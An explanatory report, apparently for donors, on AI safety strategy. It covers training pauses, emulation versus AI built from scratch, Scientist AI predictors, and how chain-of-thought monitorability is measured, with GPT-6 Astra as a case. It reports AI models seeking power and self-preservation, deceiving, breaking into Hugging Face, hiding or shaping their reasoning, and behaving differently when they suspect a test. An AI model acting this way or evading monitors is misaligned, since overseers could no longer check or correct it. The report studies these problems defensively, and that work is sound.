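The length of a pause also affects whether it preserves options. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes an AI Futures Project proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040, which would leave the final decision to people who know more. The US congressman Greg Casar has instead proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. A permanent ban gives up the benefits for good, unless a later government repeals it. Cappelen and colleagues point out that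 a ban would have to be stable to protect humanity for thousands of years, and that the line between permitted and forbidden AI would be fuzzy. Clearer lines, such as outlawing all machine learning or even programming languages, would be far more drastic.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company mainly wanted time to secure its model weights and improve the model's alignment. No security incident prompted the decision, and Amodei said Anthropic would extend the delay if necessary. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American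 companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

The AI Futures Project's model gives a much smaller figure for the effect on dangerous capabilities. Lifland compares it with waiting periods, during which a company may not use a new frontier model for research to make later models more capable. Anthropic is trying a 14-day period, and Amodei has suggested that the law require 60 to 90 days.

| Measure | Median delay, according to the model |
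|---|---|
| Delaying one pretraining run by six weeks | 2 to 3 days for dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day waiting period, kept up while AI progress accelerates | About 2 weeks for a superhuman AI researcher and 4 weeks for AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period from January 2027, applied to every improvement | About 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months for the same milestones |

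So delaying training by 42 days postpones the danger by only about 5–7% of that time, probably because research continues in the meantime and the later run can start with better methods. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect, and this autumn's speed-up in AI progress also surprised the forecasters who built it, so the exact figure deserves little weight. The contrast with the waiting periods is more informative, because it suggests that limiting how AI speeds up AI research matters more than when one training run begins.

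Days of delay are an incomplete measure of risk reduction. If Anthropic used the six weeks to prevent a theft of the model or correct a dangerous flaw in the model's goals, the delay could reduce risk considerably even if powerful AI arrived at almost the same time. Fortune (2026) quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, making a similar point about earlier slowdowns in September. He wanted companies to use the extra time for serious preventive controls, which still seemed to be missing.

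The delay is so short that it probably moves little development to competitors, but it also does little to show that they would follow. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports that Anthropic had earlier said a global pause would need the leading companies to take part and a credible way to verify that they had slowed. The November delay lacks such verification. Tech Trenches' blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company saw the original start date, and that Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is finished. Some readers of Amodei's announcement wondered whether the gap was just a normal break between training runs.

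There is some evidence that it was more than that. Anthropic had already told investors in an October securities filing that it had chosen to delay pretraining by more than a month. A false statement there would carry legal risk, so even the sceptical blogger believes something changed. A competitor deciding whether to slow down in return would want firmer proof. Independent evaluators with access to training schedules and computing records could provide it, but to know what the company had originally planned, they would have to be in place before a pause began.

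## Choosing between paths to powerful AI

Pauses change when powerful AI arrives, but a donor can also try to influence which kind arrives first by supporting one that seems safer. The main difficulty is that different kinds of AI draw on the same knowledge, so effort meant for one can speed up another. This is a problem both for people who hope to copy the human brain before anyone builds a less familiar sort of intelligence and for those who want to replace AI agents, which pursue goals in the world, with systems that only explain and predict.

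### Three paths and Bostrom's ranking

Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, compares three paths to AI that is at least as smart as people in most respects:

- AI built from scratch comes from programmers who devise their own algorithms for intelligence.
- Brain-inspired AI, also known as neuromorphic AI, borrows some key features of the human brain's design. It would resemble human intelligence only loosely.
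- Whole brain emulation is a computer simulation of a particular brain, detailed enough to reproduce its behaviour. Scientists would scan a person's brain, turn the scan into a model and run the model on a computer.

Today's language models are closest to AI built from scratch. They learn from human writing, but Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* points out that their architecture differs from the brain's, much as an aeroplane's design differs from a bird's.

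In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom ranked brain-inspired AI as the most dangerous of the three. It would be messier than AI built from scratch and so harder to align with human values. Unlike an emulation, it would also not inherit a person's compassion. Eth draws the result as a J-shaped curve, in which expected safety falls as a design becomes more like the brain, then rises steeply as it approaches an exact copy.

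Bostrom was less sure how to rank the other two. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group summary of his argument, lists three possible advantages of emulations, each with a counterargument. People understand human minds better than artificial ones, but they would understand a modified emulation less well. Emulations would inherit human values, but a copy good enough to do paid work might not be faithful enough to keep those values, and people are often not very nice. Finally, emulations might improve more slowly than other AI, which would make them easier to control. But slower change would give several rival groups time to become powerful, which Bostrom considers bad.

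Bostrom doubts the emulation path mainly because humanity would probably have to survive two dangerous transitions instead of one. The brain's structure limits how far anyone can improve an emulation, whereas AI built from scratch has no such limit. Even if emulations came first, they or other people would probably go on to build the more powerful AI. Eth reads Bostrom as leaning towards AI built from scratch for this reason.

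The second transition could be milder than a first encounter with the same technology. Emulations would already be fast and numerous, so new AI would have less of an advantage over them, and an AI might be easier to control if the difference in ability were smaller. The group that developed emulations first might also have a large enough lead to build the next kind of AI without rushing. According to the summary, Bostrom concludes that emulation probably reduces the risk of the first transition but that the total risk of both is unclear.

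### Eth's case for emulation first

Eth agrees that the second transition would probably be more dangerous than the arrival of emulations, but argues that emulations would make it safer.

The arrival of brain emulations seems manageable to Eth because an emulation of a decent person would already have decent values. Programmers building an AI from scratch would have to specify values such as fairness and then get the AI to adopt them. Brains also tolerate small disturbances, so minor copying errors might do little harm. Psychologists could screen emulations for antisocial tendencies. If one turned out to be hostile, it would start with roughly human abilities, and none of the billions of people with such abilities has taken over the world. This comparison is too reassuring because an emulation, unlike a person, could make thousands of copies of itself.

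The emulations could then work on the second transition. If society chose unusually intelligent and ethical people to scan, it would have an excellent team of safety researchers. The economist Robin Hanson, whose work Eth uses, estimates that emulations might typically think about 1,000 times faster than humans. At that speed, they could do decades of research in weeks and give a new AI far more feedback about human values than humans could. Eth argues that if such a team could not build safe AI, ordinary people would be even less likely to.

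Hanson's forecast also gives a reason for doubt, because he imagines an economy in which emulations do almost all the work and the market favours the most profitable workers over the kindest. He expects emulations to be more patient, less prone to mistakes and perhaps better at coordinating than people today, all of which would help. But their economy would be more competitive than ours, so firms racing to build AI might treat safeguards as dispensable.

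Eth's comparison is also dated, because language models pick up a detailed picture of human values from text without anyone having to define concepts such as fairness. They may not act on those values, but AI built from scratch no longer has to start with a programmer's list of values.

### Adding up the risks

The choice depends heavily on the second transition, as a hypothetical example illustrates. Suppose AI built from scratch carries a 20% risk of existential catastrophe if it comes first. If emulations come first, they carry a 5% risk, and if humanity survives their arrival, the AI that follows carries an 8% risk.

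Risk on the emulation path: 1 − (0.95 × 0.92) = 12.6%

The emulation path is safer here even though it has two dangerous stages. But if the later AI carried a risk above about 15.8%, the emulation path would be more dangerous than building AI from scratch straight away.

Now suppose brain-inspired AI carries a 30% risk. A donor funds emulation research, which makes it less likely that AI built from scratch comes first. Let *x* be the amount of probability that shifts from AI built from scratch to emulation, and *y* the amount that shifts to brain-inspired AI.

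Change in total risk: (0.30 − 0.20)*y* − (0.20 − 0.126)*x* = 0.1*y* − 0.074*x*

The research lowers total risk only if it raises the chance of emulation by at least 1.35 times as much as it raises the chance of brain-inspired AI. For example, adding two percentage points to the chance of emulation and one to the chance of brain-inspired AI lowers total risk by 0.048 points, while adding one point to each raises it by 0.026 points.

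For the general formula, let *S* be the risk from AI built from scratch, *B* the risk from brain-inspired AI and *E* the total risk on the emulation path. If *B* is greater than *S* and *S* is greater than *E*, emulation research lowers the risk when:

*x*/*y* > (*B* − *S*)/(*S* − *E*)

*E* is equal to 1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*), where *a* is the risk when emulations arrive and *b* the risk in the second transition. The required ratio is very sensitive to *b*:

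| Risk in the second transition (*b*) | Total risk on the emulation path | Required ratio of *x* to *y* |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 8.8% | 0.89 |
| 8% | 12.6% | 1.35 |
| 12% | 16.4% | 2.8 |
| 15% | 19.25% | 13.3 |
| 16% | 20.2% | No ratio is enough |

Nobody can estimate *b* to within a few percentage points, because it is the risk from a technology that does not exist yet, and neither do the minds that would build it. A donor whose credence covers the whole range in the table cannot tell whether emulation research helps, even if they know exactly how it would shift the probabilities.

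The formula also assumes that the research leaves the risk on each path unchanged. But the research might speed up every kind of AI, a familiar way for safety research to backfire. Suppose AI built from scratch still has a 90% chance of coming first, and its earlier arrival raises its risk from 20% to 20.1%. That adds 0.09 percentage points to total risk, more than the 0.048 points saved in the favourable case.

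### Whether partial progress does harm

Some people who would welcome a finished emulation still oppose the research that leads to one. A faithful copy of a person has to reproduce the brain's wiring, the behaviour of many types of cell, and how connections change over seconds, hours and days. Some of this is much harder to discover than the rest, so scientists will understand many parts of the brain long before they can copy a whole one. A project that solved anywhere from 5% to 95% of the problem might show AI companies how the brain learns without producing a trustworthy digital person. In the formula, *y* could start growing early while *x* stayed close to zero until the project was nearly complete.

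Researchers could try to avoid this in several ways. They could use machine learning to fill the gaps in their knowledge, training the unknown parts of the model until the whole model performed well. But that would make it more capable without making it more human, which would remove the main reason to trust it. They could leave out the mechanisms of learning, but then the emulation could not form lasting memories and would be of little use. Or they could keep the work secret until it was finished, which would be difficult for a project that needed many specialists over many years.

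The researcher Carl Shulman distinguished between which path is safer and what extra effort would achieve. He reported that colleagues at two institutes concerned with existential risk thought brain emulation would probably be a safer first step than AI built from scratch, though he warned that further analysis could easily change this judgement. He was much less sure that speeding up emulation was the best use of a donor's money. Brain scanning and neuroscience might produce powerful AI well before an emulation. The theory needed for safe AI might also take longer to develop than institutions for governing emulations, in which case work on the theory should start first. A danger that arrives with little warning may also deserve more effort from people who plan ahead, because few others will prepare for it.

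A donor could respond by funding only the parts of the research that favour emulation. Eth proposes nanoscale neural probes, tiny sensors that could record what happens inside the cells of a living brain. Much of the brain's computation occurs at that scale, so Eth thinks a faithful copy would need such probes, while brain-inspired AI might need only general principles. However, Bostrom and Anders Sandberg have argued that emulation could succeed without the probes, by combining automated scans of sliced brains with laboratory experiments.

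The probes would also help brain-inspired AI overtake AI built from scratch. Eth replies that emulation and brain-inspired AI rely on similar science and would probably arrive close together, whereas AI built from scratch might come much earlier or later. Speeding up one technology by a few years is more likely to change which of two arrives first if they would otherwise arrive close together. The probes might therefore take more probability from brain-inspired AI than they gave to it, which would make *y* negative. The research would then lower the risk for any positive *x*, as long as the emulation path was safer.

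Other researchers defend connectomics, the mapping of the brain's wiring. One argument is that the cortex learns in much the same way throughout, so small studies can already reveal most of what AI companies would want to know about it. But instincts such as compassion seem to depend on many specialised groups of neurons elsewhere in the brain. A complete map would help scientists find these groups, and might teach them something about designing AI that cares about people.

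Sceptics of the spillover also point out that neuroscience has contributed little to recent AI. On one rough estimate, spending $100 million on emulation would bring advanced AI forward by only about a day. Critics of emulation research reply that little has spilled over because little has worked, and that a project close to success would produce much more that AI developers could use. This reply is convincing for a project that aims at a complete emulation, but less convincing for a wiring map, which would not by itself show how brains learn.

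### Emulation research in 2026

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) divides brain emulation research into recording brain activity, reconstructing the brain's wiring and simulating brains. Reconstruction has advanced quickly. In September 2026, Google Research and the Janelia research campus published a map of a male fruit fly's central nervous system, with over 166,000 neurons and about 125 million connections. But such a map does not capture all the electrical properties of the cells or the behaviour of their chemical signals (ilSoftware.it, *La mappa del cervello di una mosca ora fa girare DOOM*).

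Simulations have also improved. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems demonstrated a model of 139,255 fly neurons that makes a virtual body walk and groom itself. According to Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026), the model cannot form memories because it has no rules for changing its connections.

Lifelike movement is weak evidence of a faithful copy. In *The digital sphinx* (2026), Tuthill and three co-authors linked the wiring of a nematode worm to a simulated fly's body, using reinforcement learning to train a separate network to translate the worm's nerve signals into leg movements. The fly walked realistically, although a worm has no legs and the combination made no biological sense. Screening emulations only by their behaviour could likewise pass an unfaithful copy, which weakens Eth's suggestion that psychologists could check emulations for safety.

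Models of larger brains are more simplified. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It’s Wildly Realistic* describes a simulation of the mouse cortex on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku that has nearly ten million neurons and 26 billion connections but leaves out the rest of the brain. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain contains. Asimov Press notes that they estimated the wiring from an MRI scan a million times coarser than the width of a cell, and gave each neuron only a tenth to a fifth of its real number of connections. Even with 14,000 graphics processors, the model ran at 1/120th of normal speed.

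In his essay, Max Schons expects the first emulations of flies or fish larvae within years, and of a human brain within a few decades. He guesses that the first human model might come in the late 2040s if work on small brains succeeds, but that it could easily take another 20 to 50 years.

Language models are improving much faster. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, estimate that the effective computing power available for AI, which accounts for better algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. They credit current AI with proving a result about how solutions to the equations of fluid flow can break down, and with translating a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks.

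A donor who accepts the AI Futures Project's forecasts would expect emulation to arrive about 20 years too late. Emulation is more likely to arrive in time under the slower forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute's experts, though AI could become dangerous well before it reaches the milestone they forecast.

Early emulations would also be too slow and expensive for the job Eth has in mind. With present hardware, a detailed emulation could perhaps think five times as fast as a person, far short of Hanson's 1,000. It might need around 20,000 advanced AI chips. At $2 an hour per chip, it would cost $40,000 an hour to run, much more than hiring the person whose brain it copied.

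A long international halt to AI development could give emulation time to catch up. If researchers were allowed to use the AI they already had, they might finish much sooner than the 2040s, although growing cells, testing the method on mice and scanning a human brain would probably still take at least a year. But the same AI could redo most of today's research faster and better, so a donation now might bring the first emulation forward by only a few days or weeks. The choice between emulation and AI built from scratch is therefore still open for people who expect slow AI progress or a lasting halt, but probably not for most other donors.

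### Systems that predict without acting

The choice between agents and predictors is more urgent because companies are building agents now. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) traces much of the danger from agents to two training methods. The first, reinforcement learning, rewards an AI for results. Staying switched on and gaining power help with almost any goal, so a capable agent may learn to seek both. The second, imitation of human text, can pass on people's drive for self-preservation and capacity for deceit.

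The proposed "Scientist AI" would try to understand the world without trying to change it. A world model would produce theories that could explain the available data, and an inference machine would use those theories to estimate the probability that an answer is true. The inference machine would weight every theory by its probability rather than rely only on the most likely one.

As an invented example, suppose an agent asks permission to change a power grid's settings. One theory has a 90% chance of being right and implies a 0.1% risk of serious harm. Another has a 10% chance of being right and implies a 30% risk.

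Overall risk: (0.9 × 0.001) + (0.1 × 0.3) = 3.1%

If the operators accept at most a 1% risk, the Scientist AI should block the action. A system that relied only on the more likely theory would allow it.

Bengio and colleagues suggest that a Scientist AI could help human scientists with their research, act as a guardrail that checks agents' planned actions, and help people build even more intelligent systems safely. To keep it from becoming an agent itself, they propose a training objective that does not depend on the effects of its answers. Users could also ask for predictions about an imagined world in which the AI has no influence. An election forecast made this way could not be a disguised attempt to sway voters.

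They expect more computing power to make such a system safer by bringing its estimates closer to the single best answer the data support. By contrast, more computing power helps an agent find loopholes in its instructions.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up paper, develops the argument mathematically. It proposes that developers label most training text as a particular source's claim and not as fact. If someone writes that they would do anything to survive, the predictor should treat this as evidence about the writer and not as a goal to adopt. The proposal also requires that training never reward a prediction for its effects on the world.

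Given certain assumptions, they prove that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. The proof concerns disasters that are hard to cause by accident. Such a disaster would get past the guardrail only if the predictor underestimated harm in a coordinated way across many questions. They argue that only a tiny share of possible predictors would do this, and that training does not favour these predictors.

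The result covers only hidden goals within the predictor, not mistakes due to missing data or too little computing power. A guardrail could still approve a disastrous action if the data gave no sign of the danger. The paper also sets out what the labelling of text has to achieve without providing a finished method, and the proof would not apply to a system that did not meet those requirements.

### Misuse and the pull towards agents

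Anyone with access to a good predictor could turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking which action is most likely to achieve a goal, carrying it out and reporting what happened. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this and call for technical guardrails, security and laws to prevent it. But a group that stole the predictor could run it without any guardrail.

This is another case of spillover, so the same formula applies. Suppose ordinary agents carry a 20% risk, predictors 5%, and unguarded agents built from predictors 30%. If predictors never led to anything else, research on them would reduce risk as long as it moved at least 0.67 times as much probability to predictors as to unguarded agents. But people may later use predictors to build more powerful agents. If that second transition carried a further risk of 8%, the total for that path would be 12.6% and the required ratio would again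 rise to 1.35.

Economic pressure makes such a transition likely. Genewein and colleagues, who mostly work at Google DeepMind, agree that a system could be extremely intelligent without being an agent, but they expect the systems with the greatest impact to be fully autonomous. Human supervision is slow and expensive, so businesses want AI that can work without it. Google DeepMind has a commercial interest in agents, but Bengio and colleagues describe much the same pressure from competition between companies and between armed forces. They hope that safe access to many of AI's benefits would make it easier for countries to agree on limits for agents. That is plausible for medical research, where a good prediction is valuable in itself, but less so for military uses, where waiting for a person to decide could be a serious disadvantage.

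Genewein and colleagues also question whether a predictor can avoid being an agent. A predictor's answers affect the world it will later make predictions about. If its goal is to minimise future errors, it has an incentive to make the world more predictable or to steer users towards easier questions. Bengio and colleagues try to remove this incentive by training the predictor on a fixed dataset, so that it gains nothing from changing the future.

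That seems a good answer as long as developers keep to the rule, which also forbids letting the effects of one predictor's answers influence which one they select next. A company that kept whichever version its customers liked best would break the rule, perhaps without noticing. Over several generations, it could end up with predictors that told people what they wanted to hear.

Guardrails are the use that depends least on companies resisting competition, because a company can keep its agents and add a predictor to check them. The predictor can evaluate an agent's proposed actions even if the agent's reasoning is hidden. If guardrails prevented 40% of the catastrophes that agents would otherwise cause, they would reduce a risk of 20% to 12%. But companies that trusted them might give agents more power. If that raised the risk without guardrails to 35%, guardrails would reduce it only to 21%,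 slightly above the original 20%.

Bengio and colleagues plan to work on quick versions of their proposal alongside ambitious ones, because nobody knows how soon AI will match human abilities. A donor who expects decisive AI in 2027 has reason to fund guardrails for the agents that companies already use, and to insist on limits to what those agents may do. A donor who expects to have decades would do better to fund a new kind of predictor, trained on carefully labelled data.

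## Readable and hidden reasoning in AI designs

A donor who expects companies to keep building agents can still try to influence how easily people can check those agents. Current language models solve hard problems by writing out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A person or another AI system can read these steps for signs of trouble. Monitorability is how well an observer can tell from this text what a model is doing and why. Some newer designs do more of their reasoning in internal numbers that nobody can read. Preferring readable designs therefore seems a sensible precaution, though it is robust only if the text stays informative and companies do not lose readability in some other way.

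### Why a standard transformer has to write things down

Nearly all leading language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them in a fixed stack of layers. Each layer passes its results to the layer above. After the top layer, the model outputs one new token, adds it to the text and starts again from the bottom.

Information can travel up the model's stack of layers and from earlier tokens to later ones. It can return to lower layers only through the tokens the model writes. Suppose a problem needs 1,000 layers' worth of calculation in which every step depends on the one before. A model with 100 layers has to go through its stack at least ten times, so it must write down intermediate results at least nine times. A wider model would not avoid this, because width allows more calculations at once but not more in a row.

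Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that transformers must use the chain of thought as working memory for sufficiently difficult tasks. People can usually understand this text because models first learn to write by imitating humans. But Korbak and colleagues caution that the text may show only the harmless part of the reasoning. They also note that a model doesn't need to write out its reasoning on easier tasks, so any text it produces there reflects a habit that further training could remove.

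Even so, reading models' chains of thought has been useful. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, it was one of the few ways to work out what had happened, according to Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank (Kahn 2026, *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model ...*).

Other designs can do long calculations without writing them out. A looped transformer, or recurrent-depth model, runs its results through the same block of layers several times before it outputs a token. The blog post *The Specter Of Neuralese* describes a four-layer model that goes through its second and third layers three times, in the order 1, 2, 3, 2, 3, 2, 3, 4, so the four layers perform eight steps. A recurrent network carries an internal state from each token to the next. A model with a latent chain of thought feeds its final internal state back into the first layer instead of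 turning it into a word.

Companies have a commercial reason to try these designs. Kahn cites studies in which looped transformers matched ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power.

### Measuring how much reasoning can stay hidden

Counting layers is a poor way to compare such designs, since engineers can define a layer in different ways. In March 2026, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah of Google DeepMind proposed a more general measure, opaque serial depth, in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. It is the length of the longest calculation a model can do between points that a human can interpret. To calculate it, they treat the model as a circuit of simple operations, mark the interpretable points, such as the tokens, and look for the longest path between two of them that doesn't pass through a third.

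The definition uses the shallowest circuit that gives the same outputs as the model, so the measured depth does not depend on how programmers wrote the code. A limit on the circuit's size rules out a table that lists the answer to every possible input. Finding the shallowest circuit is probably impractical for a large model, but any circuit that works gives an upper bound on the depth.

An operation on two numbers, such as adding or multiplying them, counts as one step, as does a simple function of a single number. Operations that can happen at the same time share a step. Adding four numbers therefore takes two steps, one to add them in pairs and one to add the two results. In general, adding *n* numbers takes log₂ *n* steps, rounded up.

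Brown-Cohen and colleagues work through a small network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output. Each hidden neuron's final step is an activation function, which here replaces negative numbers with zero.

| Part of the network | Multiply by weights | Add four numbers | Activation function | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | 1 | not needed | 1 | 2 |
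| Second hidden layer | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Output | 1 | 2 | not needed | 3 |
| **Total depth** | | | | **9** |

If each hidden layer had 16 neurons instead of four, the number of connections between the hidden layers would rise from 16 to 256. But each sum would take only four steps instead of two, so the depth would rise only from 9 to 13. A network can thus grow much larger without being able to do much longer hidden calculations.

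The same holds for real models. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give an upper bound of 4,490 steps for Google's Gemma 3 model with 1 billion parameters and 11,662 for the one with 27 billion. The larger model has 27 times as many parameters, but its bound is only 2.6 times as high. The length of the text matters even less. For the smaller model, the bound is 4,370 + 8 log₂ *T*, where *T* is the number of tokens. At the maximum length, log₂ *T* is 15, so the text adds only 120 steps.

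Recurrent networks behave very differently. Leaving out constant factors, opaque serial depth grows as follows:

Standard transformer: *L* × (log *T* + log *D*)

Recurrent network: (*L* + *T*) × log *D*

*L* is the number of layers, *T* is the number of tokens (prompt, chain of thought and answer), and *D* is how many numbers the model uses to represent each token internally. Each layer of a transformer may have to add up values across all the tokens and all *D* numbers, which takes about log *T* + log *D* steps. In a recurrent network, a hidden calculation can move from token to token as well as up through the *L* layers, so the number of steps depends on *T* rather than log *T*.

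Suppose *L* is 100, *D* is 8,192 and *T* is 131,072. With logarithms to base 2, the transformer's formula gives 100 × (17 + 13) = 3,000. The recurrent network's formula gives 131,172 × 13, or about 1.7 million. Doubling the length of the text raises the transformer's figure to 3,100 and the recurrent network's to about 3.4 million.

A looped transformer is a milder case. If it runs through its whole stack *k* times for each token, this multiplies *L* by *k*, while *T* stays inside the logarithm. Two loops therefore at most double the depth, however long the text is. At the other extreme, Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider models with a permanent memory that nobody can read. Any amount of earlier calculation could have produced its contents, so the depth has no limit.

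### Deciding what counts as readable

Depth depends on which points someone marks as interpretable, so one model can get very different scores. DiffusionGemma, which Google DeepMind released in 2026, starts with a block of random tokens and revises the whole block in up to 48 rounds, instead of writing one token after another. Between rounds it passes on its current tokens and, for each position, a list of numbers that blends several possible words.

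*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, June 2026) calculates a bound on DiffusionGemma's depth under two assumptions. If nobody can read what passes between rounds, the bound is 608,016 steps, 28.6 times that of the corresponding Gemma 4 model. If people can read it, the bound is 23,571 steps, only 1.1 times that of the Gemma 4 model.

They then tested which assumption was closer to the truth. When they cut each blend down to its eight most probable tokens, the model did as well as before on coding, mathematics and science tests. Keeping only tokens with a probability above 3% also did no harm, and most of these tokens were guesses at the final text or at nearby words. A second model could answer questions about DiffusionGemma's behaviour from its written reasoning about as well as it could for Gemma 4.

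A design that looks opaque can be fairly readable in practice. Engels and colleagues warn against assuming the same of future models. DiffusionGemma's design pushes its internal numbers towards the ones that stand for words, and a different design or a lot of reinforcement learning might make those numbers much harder to read. Even in DiffusionGemma, every token in a block can change in every round, so it is harder to reconstruct how the model reached its answer than to read its internal numbers at a given moment.

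Experiments like these are possible only once a model exists. By then the company has spent the money and is less likely to abandon the design. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, propose a version that a company can calculate before training. In this paper from November 2026, a point counts as readable if it meets three conditions:

- The model first learned to produce human-understandable material at that point, such as text, code or images.
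- The outputs are still limited to that material, with no invented symbols and no blends of several words.
- Nobody has changed the model so that it treats these outputs as a different kind of data.

The answer follows from the architecture, the training plan and how the company intends to run the model. Sheffield and colleagues find that, across models whose parameters are public, this kind of depth closely follows the number of layers and has risen slowly in recent years. Scaling up ordinary transformers would probably continue the slow rise, but some designs with latent reasoning could increase the depth enormously.

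Because the measure gives an early answer, it ignores most of what happens later. For example, reinforcement learning could turn a chain of thought into gibberish without changing the score. The rule can also be too strict. Taken literally, it seems to count DiffusionGemma's blends of words as unreadable, which would give the model the higher figure, although experiments suggest the lower one is fairer. Sheffield and colleagues present the measure as a complement to direct tests of monitorability, and it works best as a warning that a planned design needs such tests.

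### GPT-6 Astra

The dispute became urgent in September 2026, when the technology publication The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, used recurrent depth in part of its architecture. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. According to Kahn, several experts were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further.

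Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the computational depth of the company's current frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", its leading model of 2023. The online essay *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* quotes his statement in full. Its author finds the statement fairly reassuring, guesses that Astra runs its loop three or four times, and sees no reason why a model with 32 layers that runs twice should be harder to monitor than one with 64 layers that runs once.

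Pachocki's statement does not address how easily the depth could increase. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt compared the number of loops to a dial that OpenAI might have set low for now but could easily turn up. An ordinary transformer has no such dial, because adding layers means training a larger model. It is unclear whether adding loops would be worthwhile. According to a literature summary that an AI model wrote for the essay, one looped model from 2025 averaged 32 loops, but the largest published one, from July 2026, uses only two.

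Astra's written reasoning did become harder to monitor. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety documentation released with the model, compares Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, mainly using tests from OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025). In one kind of test, researchers add a hint to a question, and a second model tries to work out from the chain of thought whether the hint influenced the answer. In another, the second model has to identify the steps the first took to solve a problem.

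Monitors that saw only the chain of thought did worse with Astra than with Sol at most lengths of text, mainly because Astra writes less and sometimes writes nothing. When Astra wrote at length, most of the gap disappeared, except in two of the test environments. Monitors that saw only actions did better with Astra than with Sol, but monitors that saw both actions and reasoning generally did worse.

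Two other changes help explain the result. First, Astra can solve harder mathematics problems without writing any reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute estimated that Sol could solve 3.6-minute problems half the time this way, and Astra 30.9-minute problems, though Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. Second, Astra is much better at controlling the form of its written reasoning. When researchers asked models to follow rules such as using only lowercase letters in the chain of thought, Astra succeeded in 60.9% of chains of about 1,000 tokens, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI found that reasoning models struggled with such rules and concluded that this ability was unlikely to be a major risk at the time.

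OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, says the model is harder to monitor because it has more control over its written reasoning on simpler tasks and needs fewer written steps. But the announcement cites only tests in which the model was explicitly asked to avoid detection. That understates the problem, because the tests with hints and problem-solving steps contained no such request.

### Better behaviour, weaker monitoring

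The same announcement reports much better behaviour on an internal benchmark of computer-use tasks, where the share of runs with unwanted outcomes fell from 22.0% for Sol to 2.4% for Astra. OpenAI chose tasks that were likely to provoke mistakes such as unauthorised purchases or leaks of private data, so neither figure is an estimate of how often such outcomes occur in normal use.

In what seems to be a closely related test in the system card, the share falls from 18.8% to 3.4%. It falls from 8.0% to 3.0% with the default instructions, which tell the model when to ask for permission. These figures may differ from the announcement's because the announcement used a generic set-up so that it could include competitors' models. Across all the figures, the improvement ranges from a factor of less than three to a factor of nine.

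The effect of weaker monitoring depends on how often a system fails. In the announcement's main figures, 22% of Sol's runs and 2.4% of Astra's contain a failure. If monitors missed 10% of Sol's failures, a number chosen only for illustration, 2.2% of its runs would contain an unnoticed failure. Monitors would have to miss 92% of Astra's failures to produce the same rate.

| Source and set-up | Failures, Sol | Failures, Astra | Share of Astra's failures that monitors could miss before it does worse |
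|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement, no extra safeguards | 22.0% | 2.4% | 92% |
| System card, no permission instructions | 18.8% | 3.4% | 55% |
| System card, with permission instructions | 8.0% | 3.0% | 27% |
| Announcement, with automatic review of actions | 4.3% | 1.8% | 24% |

Almost any loss of monitorability seems worth accepting with the first pair of figures, but the trade-off is much closer in the last two rows. Those rows are probably more relevant, since users normally have safeguards in place.

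The calculation also assumes that the test results reflect how Astra behaves elsewhere, and monitoring is one of the main ways to check that. In a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff, OpenAI flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. But it identified misbehaviour partly by reading the chain of thought, so some of the difference could be due to Astra writing less. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra often wrote that it might be in a test, so Apollo did not regard Astra's low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence either way. The computer-use benchmark is more convincing on this point because it measures what the model did.

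### Architecture or general ability

A company could avoid the loss of monitorability by choosing another design if recurrent depth caused it, but not if greater ability caused it, because the loss would then come with every more capable model.

The timing fits the first explanation, since Astra combines a new architecture with shorter reasoning, and more calculation before each token should reduce the need to write. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* cites an estimate that multiplying the number of layers by 1.3 doubles the difficulty, measured in minutes, of the problems a model can solve without writing. Doubling the layers would then multiply that difficulty by about six, not far below the 8.6-fold increase from Sol to Astra. This evidence is weak, however, because the essay's author has little confidence in the estimate, looped layers probably help less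 than new ones, and Pachocki compared Astra's depth with GPT-4's, not Sol's.

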